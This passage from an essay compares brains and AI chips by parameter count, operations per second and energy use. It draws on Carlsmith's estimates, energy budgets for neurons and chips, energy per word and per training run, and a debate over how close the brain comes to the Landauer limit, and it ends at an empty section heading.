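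By these counts Mistral Large 4 is at most 1% the size of a brain, yet it already does some things that few or no people can. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as fluent in more than 160 languages. Gerke reports that it solved 18 of 19 capture-the-flag exercises within 40 minutes. These are puzzles about breaking into computer systems that security specialists use for training and competition. Both results are the company's claims, and the test compared the model with other models rather than with human specialists, so it is weak evidence about whether the model is better than they are. Still, it suggests that skilled work in this field does not require 10^14 parameters.

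At least two things could explain how so few parameters can do so much. Artificial networks may get more out of each parameter, partly because training adjusts every weight according to its effect on the final error, which the brain probably can't do as directly. Or the tests may cover a small part of what brains do, leaving out most of what a person needs to move, recognise a friend and learn a new job from a few days of practice. Nobody knows how many synapses a security specialist uses to find a flaw in a program, so we can't tell from results like these how much each explanation contributes. But the results do make it hard to argue that a model can't do expert work because it has too few parameters.

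### Counting operations instead

The usual fix is to count operations per second, which addresses several of these problems. An expert that doesn't run adds nothing to the total, a reused weight counts each time the network uses it, and the measurement includes the machine's speed.

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computation it would take to match the brain. He uses four methods and gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signals.

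The calculation starts with synaptic events:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 events per second

Many earlier estimates used firing rates of 10 or 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers low rates, mostly because firing takes so much energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells.

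Next comes the cost of each event. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply, and a simple model just adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. That takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to cover complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40. This gives

10^13 × 1 to 10^15 × 100 = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

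He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which for 10^11 neurons again gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, although this is one of the larger uncertainties. Values near the middle (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per event) multiply to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to his best guess of 10^15.

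Carlsmith's result depends on counting no FLOP for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, which at one-millisecond steps means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before multiplying by the FLOP in each update. Carlsmith regards the updates made when no spike arrives as an engineering problem, not something the brain's abilities require, which seems reasonable.

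The other methods check the answer from different directions:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | synaptic events, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional: retina | Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional: retina | neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional: visual cortex | an image classifier run ten times a second | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
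| Limit | 20 watts and the least energy needed to erase a bit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | rough comparison with a 2017 GPU, the V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | ratio of communication to arithmetic in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The functional method estimates the whole brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose job a computer can already do. For the retina, the scaling factor could be anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, energy or something else. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with a classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. He then has to guess two inputs, which he calls "very made-up": what share of the visual cortex does the same job, and how much more computation a fully human-level classifier would need. In his middle case, the share is 1%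 of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and the classifier needs 100 times more computation, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The limit method derives a cap from the brain's energy budget, and the cap depends on the kind of operation. It is about 10^21 for ideal 8-bit arithmetic, and about 10^19 if each multiplication erases as many bits as current digital designs do. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict upper bound on what a computer would need, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP.

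The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move. Its two estimates conflict, and Carlsmith says he has not vetted them. The higher one, from the research group AI Impacts, estimates how many connections the brain's signals cross per second, then multiplies by 500 to 600 FLOP/s, the computing power that large supercomputers have for each such crossing per second. That ratio reflects how people chose to build supercomputers, and it isn't clear why a brain should share it.

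Together, the methods' estimates span at least nine orders of magnitude. Carlsmith still thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough. He finds the arguments that his mechanistic range is too high (noise, redundancy and the constraints under which brains evolved) more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

Published estimates could create false confidence because many are variations on the number of synapses multiplied by firing rate. Carlsmith points out that if this approach is wrong, none of those estimates is a good guide. Neuroscientists may also lack the tools to tell which details matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could record every signal. They found interesting structure in the data, but the methods did not explain how the chip processes information.

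### A million times higher

Carlsmith lists a 2015 estimate by Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, about a million times Carlsmith's best guess. At peak 8-bit speed, matching Dettmers's estimate would take about 61,000 Rubin GPUs, while one is more than enough to match Carlsmith's.

The gap comes mainly from dendrites. Branches of a dendrite can produce spikes before the cell body fires, and Dettmers argued that this makes one neuron comparable to a small convolutional network. He considered his estimate a lower bound because it left out most of what proteins and genes do inside the cell. The networks Beniaguev and colleagues trained could suggest a similar total. Carlsmith notes that if simulating each neuron takes one such network, the brain comes to about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. That is 10,000 times his own upper estimate for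 the computation that determines when a neuron fires.

Both figures measure how much ordinary arithmetic it takes to copy the details of a neuron. A program that only has to do the brain's job might not need those details. The brain's power use also gives reason to doubt that it performs 10^21 separate arithmetic operations per second, since that is about the most an ideal 8-bit computer could manage on 20 watts. Dendrites seem more likely to do something that uses little energy but takes a lot of arithmetic to imitate. The high estimates would still matter a great deal if thinking depends on the details of neurons and no shortcut exists.

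### Whether the two quantities can be compared

A more basic objection is that FLOP and synaptic events are different kinds of thing, and no fixed number of FLOP is equivalent to one synaptic event. FLOP can be used to simulate a synaptic event, but the number needed depends on how detailed the simulation is. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a brain, which range, for the same brain, from 10^15 FLOP/s when modelling whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s when modelling the random behaviour of single molecules.

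The conversion also looks absurd in the other direction. A person with pencil and paper might take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. If we rated brains by how fast they do a computer's arithmetic, just as we rate computers by how well they imitate brains, a brain would score about a sixtieth of a FLOP per second.

One can test the mechanistic approach on a machine whose true capacity is known. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, at one to two billion cycles per second, there are 3 to 7 × 10^19 switching events per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted one FLOP per event would overestimate its 8-bit performance by a factor of 2,000 to 4,000. Counting events in a brain could overestimate its capacity in the same way, or underestimate it if each synaptic event does more than one FLOP's worth of work.

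Carlsmith accepts much of this. He distinguishes several possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain." It could mean the least computation that would do the brain's tasks by any method, but one working system doesn't reveal the minimum. It could mean the least that would do them in a brain-like way, but then someone has to decide how brain-like is enough. It could mean the least for a system that engineers could realistically find through training, which raises many new questions about training. Or it could rest on some other analogy with human-built computers, which he thinks either reduces to one of the earlier meanings or raises problems of its own.

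The objection doesn't apply to his own question, whether some number of FLOP/s would be enough, because the answer depends only on whether some program, however unlike a brain, could do the same tasks within that budget. But the claim that a particular chip "equals" 17 brains requires a conversion rate between chips and brains, and nobody has a good one.

### What an operation count leaves out

Even a perfect count of operations would leave out a machine's memory and communication. Carlsmith assumes throughout that both are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore can't show which actual computers could match a person. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

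On the baseline figures, storing a network's weights takes far more GPUs than doing its arithmetic. Suppose a network has 10^14 one-byte weights and uses each once a second, as an average synapse does, on hardware that can skip idle connections without overhead. Its multiply-accumulates would take about 1% of one Rubin GPU's peak arithmetic. Fetching each weight from memory when needed would take the full bandwidth of about five GPUs, and storing the weights would take the memory of about 350. Sizing the machine by its operations alone would therefore underestimate the number of GPUs needed by a factor of about 30,000.

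A count of operations also leaves out delay. A single chip and a machine whose halves are 5,000 kilometres apart can perform the same number of operations per second. But a signal between the halves takes about 25 milliseconds each way through optical fibre, so on a task with many dependent steps, the split machine would spend most of its time waiting. The count also leaves out power, since it can be the same for a machine that draws 20 watts and one that draws a megawatt.

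## Energy: what a synaptic event, a word and a lifetime of learning cost

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a Rubin GPU with its share of a server runs on about 3,000. A watt is a joule per second, so these figures measure only how fast each uses energy. People often quote such figures to show that brains are more efficient, but efficiency also depends on how much work each does per second.

Comparing efficiency means dividing energy by a unit of work, and the result depends heavily on the unit chosen. Sandberg (2016) points out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that a computer can sum a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. At 20 watts, the brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A machine drawing 3,000 watts for ten microseconds uses 0.03 joules, so the brain needs more than two million times as much energy for this task. Chiel and colleagues get the opposite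 result by asking how much energy a computer would need to mimic a brain. They cite an estimate, based on a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain in detail, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

Estimates of the power a computer would need to match a brain can also take almost any value, depending on how many operations per second the brain is assumed to perform. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the capabilities of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second at 25 nanojoules each, his average for the computers of the time. That is more than most estimates for the brain. At a Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit efficiency, the same rate would take about 69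 megawatts, and Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 170 watts.

### Where the brain's energy goes

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a molecule they make mainly by burning glucose. Neurons use much of their ATP to run membrane pumps, which push sodium back out after each signal. In 2001 the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies and synapses. They estimated how many ions each kind of signal moves, and from that how much ATP the pumps need to move them back.

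According to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), when neurons fire four times a second, spikes use an estimated 47% of the energy, receptors on the receiving side of synapses 34%, maintaining the resting voltage 13%, and releasing and recycling transmitter the remaining 6%.

Attwell and Laughlin's estimate of the share of energy used by spikes was too high. During a spike, sodium flows in and potassium flows out. When the two flows overlap in time, they cancel, which leaves the pumps with extra work. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that this overlap quadruples the sodium a spike needs. Later recordings from cortical cells showed that the overlap multiplies it by only 1.24, and *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) revised the estimates accordingly. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity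 categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) reports a newer split for cortex at the same firing rate, with about 16% for spikes, 44% for synaptic transmission, and 40% for housekeeping plus the resting voltage.

The brain's energy use depends very little on what a person is doing. Jamadar (2025) reviewed scanning studies that track glucose use and blood flow, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. Neurons keep signalling to each other even when a person has no task. *The restless brain* gives estimates that 60–80% of the brain's energy goes to this signalling, though it advises caution about them.

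Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, count the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs as computation, and the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere, including spikes and the release of transmitter, as communication. They use scans showing that the human brain burns glucose at about 17 watts. Some of that energy becomes heat while cells make ATP. The ATP supplies about 3.1 watts to the grey matter of the cortex and 1.9 watts to white matter, which consists largely of long-distance axons. They estimate that computation in the cortex takes 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts.

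They also use the energy budget to predict how many inputs a neuron should add up before it fires. Each spike takes a lot of energy to send, so it is more efficient to do a good deal of computation for each one. The number of bits per joule peaks at about 2,000 successful synaptic transmissions per spike, close to their separate estimate of 2,500.

The factor of 35 is sensitive to how energy use is divided between computation and communication. Their April 2020 preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much. Under the newer split, counting all synaptic transmission as computation would put computation at about 1.4 watts, and everything else in the cortex would use less than three times as much. I trust the finding that communication uses more energy than computation much more than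 the exact ratio.

The same pattern is stronger in chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

### Merkle's attempt to work backwards from energy

One could estimate how many operations the brain performs per second by dividing its power by the energy each basic operation uses. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried this in his 1989 paper *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, taking the basic operation to be the movement of a spike along one millimetre of axon.

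In an axon wrapped in myelin, a spike jumps between gaps in the wrapping that are about a millimetre apart. Merkle treated each gap and the stretch of axon beside it as a capacitor, a device that stores charge, which the spike discharges and the cell then recharges. With a capacitance C of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage change V of 0.11 volts, the energy is

½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

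He estimated the brain's power at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since much of it isn't used for useful computing. Ten watts is enough for 2 × 10^15 of these jumps per second.

To convert jumps to synaptic operations, Merkle needed the typical distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, and the signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres in that time. This gives one synapse per millimetre, or about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. Combining this with estimates from synapse counts and the retina, he concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

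The capacitor calculation is sensible, but the conversion is weak because it counts the synapses on a single path from the eye to the back of the brain. A real axon branches and delivers the same spike to thousands of synapses, so that count is poor evidence of how many synapses a millimetre of axon serves.

Energy budgets also differ too much to determine how active the brain is. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* estimates that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 9.6 spikes per second per neuron, while Lennie's calculation, which Carlsmith relies on, allows fewer than two. Even a perfect budget would only limit the number of spikes and wouldn't show how much computation each one does.

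### Energy per synaptic event

Olin-Ammentorp goes in the other direction. He takes the number of synaptic events from synapse counts and firing rates, and divides by 20 watts:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.7 spikes per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule

Engineers usually express this in an equivalent unit, trillions of operations per second per watt. He compared the figures with those of 170 AI accelerators in a survey. Most fell below even the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. From the trend, he expects the gap to narrow and perhaps close within a decade.

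Halving the Rubin GPU's FLOP/s to count multiply-accumulates gives the following, at peak speed and 3,000 watts.

| | Trillion events or multiply-accumulates per joule | Picojoules (10^-12 joules) each |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10^15 synapses | 35 | 0.029 |
| Brain, 10^14 synapses | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Rubin GPU, 4-bit | 5.8 | 0.17 |
| Rubin GPU, 8-bit | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Rubin GPU, 16-bit | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Rubin GPU, 8-bit, each weight fetched for a single use | 0.0064 | 156 |

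At 8 bits, the GPU's efficiency is close to the lower estimate for the brain and one-twelfth of the higher estimate. Its 8-bit figure would rise to 4.9 if we counted only the 1,800 watts used by the chip and its memory.

A separate measurement suggests that the brain is near the efficient end of its range. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the cortex's glucose use by its synapse density, which avoids the uncertain total for the whole brain. In primates, this gives 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per second per synapse, or about 2 to 4 × 10^-14 watts. At 0.7 events per second, that is 17 to 30 trillion events per joule, six to ten times the GPU's figure at 8 bits.

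The estimate depends just as much on the firing rate. The 20 watts is the brain's measured total power, so if neurons fire more often than 0.7 times a second, each synaptic event uses less energy. At four spikes per second, the rate in Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget, there would be 20 to 200 trillion events per joule. A rate that high is less plausible in humans than in rodents, because human neurons are larger and each spike uses more energy.

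All of these figures divide the brain's total energy use among its synaptic events, but each event directly uses less. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) gives figures that add up to about 163,000 ATP molecules each time a synapse releases transmitter, mostly for pumping out the ions that enter the receiving cell. That is about 10^-14 joules, half the energy a chip uses to add two 32-bit numbers, and it agrees with the figure Sandberg reports. Many spikes also arrive without causing any release.

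The comparison favors the GPU in one way, because the GPU's figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy, while the brain's figure comes from its ordinary activity. Chips that skip work when no spike arrives could narrow the gap with the brain, but Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok calculate in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (2026) that the saving depends on the network's size and on how many of its neurons stay silent.

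### Energy per word

Measuring energy per word avoids having to decide what a synapse does. People speak at about 200 words per minute, or 3.3 per second, so Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by that rate and gets 6 joules per word. Slow speakers, at 100 words per minute, use 12 joules per word, and fast speakers, at 300, use 4.

For the machines, he took public measurements of 12 language models running on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people do. This depends on batching, however. He models the energy per token as

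E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where b is the number of inputs the machine processes together, k is the energy for work that all of them share, mainly fetching the weights, and m is the extra energy for each input. With 100 users, each token bears a hundredth of k.

For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights that uses all of them for every token, one Rubin GPU takes 3.6 milliseconds to fetch the weights. At 3,000 watts, this uses 10.9 joules, which is k. The arithmetic for one token takes another 0.024 joules. The model also has to reread stored intermediate results from each user's conversation, which other users can't share. If these come to a gigabyte per user, rereading them adds 0.16 joules, so m is about 0.18 joules.

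| Users served together | Joules per word | Words per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 135 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 129 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 109 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 67 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 32 |

With one user, the machine uses nearly four times as much energy per word as a human speaker. With about four users, it uses the same amount, and with 200 it uses about a twelfth as much as the speaker. This chip runs out of memory for stored conversations at around 218 users, so batches can't get much larger.

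These are best-case figures because they assume the GPU reaches its peak speeds. At half those speeds and the same power, it would have to serve nine users at once to match a speaker. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for each token, but even with 200 users, each one receives words about ten times as fast as a person talks.

### What to charge to a word

Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's full 20 watts towards speech, although a person who is talking is also seeing, balancing and breathing. He argues that the brain can't switch these other processes off during speech. That is reasonable if the question is how much energy it takes to keep a speaker's brain running. But if speaking raises the brain's power by 5%, as other demanding tasks do, the extra energy is only 0.3 joules per word, slightly less than the machine uses per word with 200 users.

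One could equally well count the whole body's energy, since the brain can't work without it. The body uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules per spoken word. In a comment under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a machine using a kilowatt per agent would be 100 times less efficient than a brain, which he puts at 10 watts, but only ten times less efficient than a whole body. One could also include the energy the brain uses when a person isn't talking. Someone who speaks for an hour a day says about 12,000 words, and dividing the brain's daily energy by that number gives 144 joules per word.

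The largest omission on the machine's side is hidden text. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and users may see little of them. At half a joule per word, a model that writes more than about 12 hidden tokens for every visible one uses more energy per visible word than a person speaking.

People also think before they answer, so comparing finished pieces of work seems fairer. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a 500-word memo. The brain uses 72 kilojoules, or 20 watt-hours, in that time. If a model writes 1,000 visible tokens and 20,000 hidden ones to produce the memo, it uses about 5 kilojoules when serving 200 users at once and about 230 when serving one. If the memos are equally good, the brain uses about a third as much energy as the model serving one user and nearly 15 times as much as the model serving 200.

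The 3,000 watts excludes the data centre's cooling and power conversion, but even if those added 50%, the batched memo would take only about 7 kilojoules. Underused servers could raise the figure more, because idle machines still draw power and the total is divided among fewer users.

### Energy for a lifetime of learning

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy a person's education takes by multiplying the body's 100 watts by 25 years. He finds that the result, about 22 megawatt-hours, is roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training the largest models in his comparison takes thousands of megawatt-hours, and each thousand would power about 46 people for 25 years.

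He counts the whole body's energy here because people learn partly by moving around and gathering information, whereas his figure for speech counts only the brain's. If he counted only the brain's energy for learning too, the total for 25 years would be 4.4 megawatt-hours, and the machines' energy use relative to a person's would be five times higher.

Newer chips can train a model with less energy. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to change the weights. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A Rubin GPU running at 40% of its peak speed could do that with about 70 megawatt-hours in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 3 times the energy of a 25-year upbringing, or about 300 megawatt-hours in 16-bit, which is about 14 times.

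Much of the difference comes from the amount of text the model needs. Chinchilla's training text was about 700 billion words. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 180 million by the age of 25, nearly 4,000 times fewer. The 8-bit training run would use about 0.4 joules per word, and the person over 400. The model therefore uses much less energy per word but also learns much less from each one. A method that let models learn from less text could close the gap without any change in hardware. The person has also learned from sights, sounds and touch, which this comparison leaves out.

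The 22 megawatt-hours leaves out the energy used over the hundreds of millions of years in which the brain evolved, which is a common objection to the figure. But it isn't clear how much of evolution to count as training. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while Olin-Ammentorp puts the information stored in the brain's synapses at 59 to 590 terabytes, so genes can't specify most synaptic strengths individually. Genes seem closer to the design of a network and its learning rules than to its trained weights. The counterpart of evolution in AI would be the research behind a model, including failed experiments and abandoned training runs, and the training figures above leave out that energy too.

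A company can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it likes, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning. If a model takes 70 megawatt-hours to train and its copies write a trillion words in total, training adds 0.25 joules to each word. A person who talks for an hour a day over a 50-year working life says about 220 million words, so a 25-year upbringing adds about 360 joules to each word.

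## How far brains and chips are from the physical minimum of energy

A brain uses roughly 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per synaptic event, and a Rubin GPU at peak speed uses about 0.34 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate. Both could be close to the physical minimum, or both could waste nearly all the energy they use. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses half a million times the minimum, while Cannell estimates about ten times. Their estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, although both start from the same physical law.

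### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before, so two possible starting states become one.
2. At the level of individual particles, physics never merges two histories into one. The difference between the two starting states has to pass into the surroundings, which now have twice as many possible arrangements.
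3. Doubling the number of possible arrangements raises the entropy of the surroundings by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

It is convenient to give such small energies in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. The limit is then a little under 0.02 eV. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

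20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Carlsmith uses this as the starting point for the limit method. If an ideal 8-bit operation erases eight bits, the cap is about 10^21 operations per second.

We can learn very little from the cap about what the brain does, because a 20-watt heating pad at body temperature has the same cap and computes nothing. The cap also applies only to erasures, and some hard computations need none. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a huge amount of work, but in principle no information has to be lost, because multiplying the factors gives the number back.

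David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, urged caution about applying Landauer's principle to the brain when Carlsmith consulted him. The principle concerns the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, but a brain constantly takes in new input and runs many computations at once, while its entropy stays roughly steady. Wolpert thought a rigorous calculation would take a large research project.

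The cap allows about 10 million to 100 million erasures per synaptic event in the brain. Any estimate of how close the brain is to the minimum therefore depends almost entirely on how many erasures one thinks a synaptic event requires.

### Cannell's higher minimum

Cannell accepts the Landauer limit but thinks no useful computer can reach it. In *Brain Efficiency* he derives a much higher minimum from the energy he thinks reliable bits, wires and synapses each require.

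A device that stores a bit needs an energy barrier between its 0 state and its 1 state, and random heat sometimes knocks it across. With a barrier of 0.02 eV, the bit flips 49% of the time, which is useless. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1%, and at 1 eV Cannell puts it at 10^-25. A GPU with 10^10 transistors switching a billion times a second would then make about two errors a month. (The usual formula for crossing a barrier of height E, e^(−E/kT), gives closer to 10^-17 at 1 eV, or more than 100 errors a second. Raising the barrier to 1.5 eV would fix this, so the discrepancy does little harm to his argument.)

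He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Each tile copies a bit from its neighbour and loses the bit's energy as heat. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so sending one bit that far takes

10^6 × 1.6 × 10^-19 ≈ 10^-13 joules

or about 100 femtojoules (fJ). With 0.1 eV per tile and heavy error correction, it could fall to about 10 fJ. Cannell considers this an excellent fit to real chips. One design he cites managed 40.4 fJ per bit per millimetre.

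By his figures, the brain has about a billion metres of axon and dendrite carrying 10 bits per second, which takes about 1 watt at 1 eV per bit per nanometre. That data rate looks high, because he puts synapses at one spike every two seconds, so each spike would have to carry 20 bits.

For synapses, the minimum depends on precision. An analogue device represents a number by how many charge carriers (ions or electrons) cross it, and random variation in that count limits how finely it can distinguish values. If there are N carriers and each goes astray with probability α, Cannell's rule gives a precision of

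log₂N − ½ log₂(2πe × N × α(1 − α)) bits

At the brain's low voltages, α is about 0.06 and the expression reduces to almost exactly ½ log₂N, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits take about 65,000 carriers, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per carrier, one multiplication needs about 6,600 eV, or 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell notes that the number of carriers matches estimates of how many ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic transmission.

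The minimum for wiring and synapses together is between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell allows 10 watts for the whole brain, which is 5 to 50 times the minimum, or 10 to 100 times if the brain uses 20 watts. He leans towards the smaller gap. He argues that when computing takes less energy than wiring, more computing adds little to the total, so the brain probably does the higher number of operations. But that assumes the brain takes opportunities to do more for little extra energy, which is close to what he is trying to show.

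### Does a reliable bit have to lose all its energy?

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a machine can recover most of the energy in a bit's barrier when it erases the bit, even if the barrier is high. Only kT ln 2 must become heat, however reliable the bit is. DaemonicSigil points out that Michael Frank, an expert on low-energy computing, says this in the paper that Cannell cites for error rates.

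DaemonicSigil also sees no reason why a multiplication has to be analogue. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so the minimum energy for a digital multiplication is below 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain needed the randomness of an analogue signal, that would not raise this minimum, since taking in random bits from the surroundings gives energy back.

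Cannell answered that conventional computers do lose all the energy of each bit, and that recovering it would require reversible computing, which he had set aside. He cited Landauer's own analysis of switching errors and later work that estimates the smallest practical energy per bit at about 1 eV. He called the multiplication estimate nonsense because it leaves out how real multipliers work and the wires they need.

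DaemonicSigil is right about the thermodynamics, but 0.32 eV isn't a realistic target for an ordinary chip. That figure covers only the erasure of the two inputs, whereas a digital multiplier also produces many intermediate bits and normally erases them all. Carlsmith's estimate for current multiplier designs implies about 700 erasures per multiplication, or 12 eV at the Landauer limit. The gap between 12 eV and 6,600 eV is due to engineering, and an engineering bound is weaker than a thermodynamic one because somebody may invent a way around it.

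Cannell partly accepted this. Another commenter objected that he kept saying "thermodynamic limits" when he meant something narrower, and Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation."

### Does a synapse need so many molecules?

Yudkowsky raised a more direct objection in the comments under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. When a spike crosses a synapse, about 10,000 transmitter molecules carry the signal, and the cell has to take them back up. Thousands of ions flow through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them out again. Each of these movements is irreversible on its own. He could not see how such a system could be within a factor of 1,000 of the maximum possible efficiency.

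Cannell replied that Yudkowsky was underestimating how much work a synapse does. He estimated that conventional electronics needs at least 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same work, each using at least 1 eV, with ten times as much again for wiring. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the 10,000-fold redundancy was necessary.

The physicist Jess Riedel had told Carlsmith something similar three years earlier. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He cited biological systems that communicate about five bits using chemical gradients that involve billions of molecules.

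Cannell's top estimate, a million eV per synaptic event, cannot be the minimum if the brain has 10^15 synapses. At 0.7 events per second per synapse, the brain would need about 110 watts, which is more than it uses.

His more careful estimate depends on the eight bits. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found, his rule requires only about 700 carriers instead of 65,000. He responds that weights need more precision during learning than in use, because they have to accumulate many small, noisy corrections, and artificial networks seem to need around eight bits for this. He also argues that the most precise synapses use most of the total energy, because energy rises steeply with precision.

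But a synapse doesn't apply its stored weight with that precision each time it acts, because it releases transmitter at random. It is therefore hard to see why each event should require the energy of an 8-bit multiplication.

The table divides the brain's 20 watts among its synaptic events and compares the result with different views of the minimum energy one event requires. It does not include a separate minimum for wiring.

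| What one synaptic event requires | Minimum energy | How far the brain is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.02 eV | 10 million to 100 million times |
| Ideal digital 8-bit multiplication (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 eV | 560,000 to 5.6 million times |
| Analogue multiplication at 4.7 bits | 68 eV | 2,600 to 26,000 times |
| Analogue multiplication at 8 bits (Cannell) | 6,600 eV | 27 to 270 times |
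| 100,000 switches at 1 eV each (Cannell) | 100,000 eV | 2 to 18 times |

The low end of each range assumes 10^15 synapses and the high end assumes 10^14. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is close to the range in the second row, though he derived it differently, from the ions a neuron has to pump.

Even a brain in the bottom row could waste energy through an inefficient design. One commenter argued that the brain might be close to the minimum energy for the exact computation it performs, noise included, while another design could do the same thinking with far fewer operations. Cannell replied that a student's badly written program also wastes operations on a GPU, and nobody rates the GPU as less efficient because of it. Judging hardware separately from the program it runs is fair, but it does little to establish the least energy that thinking requires.

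### Does a wire pay by the nanometre?

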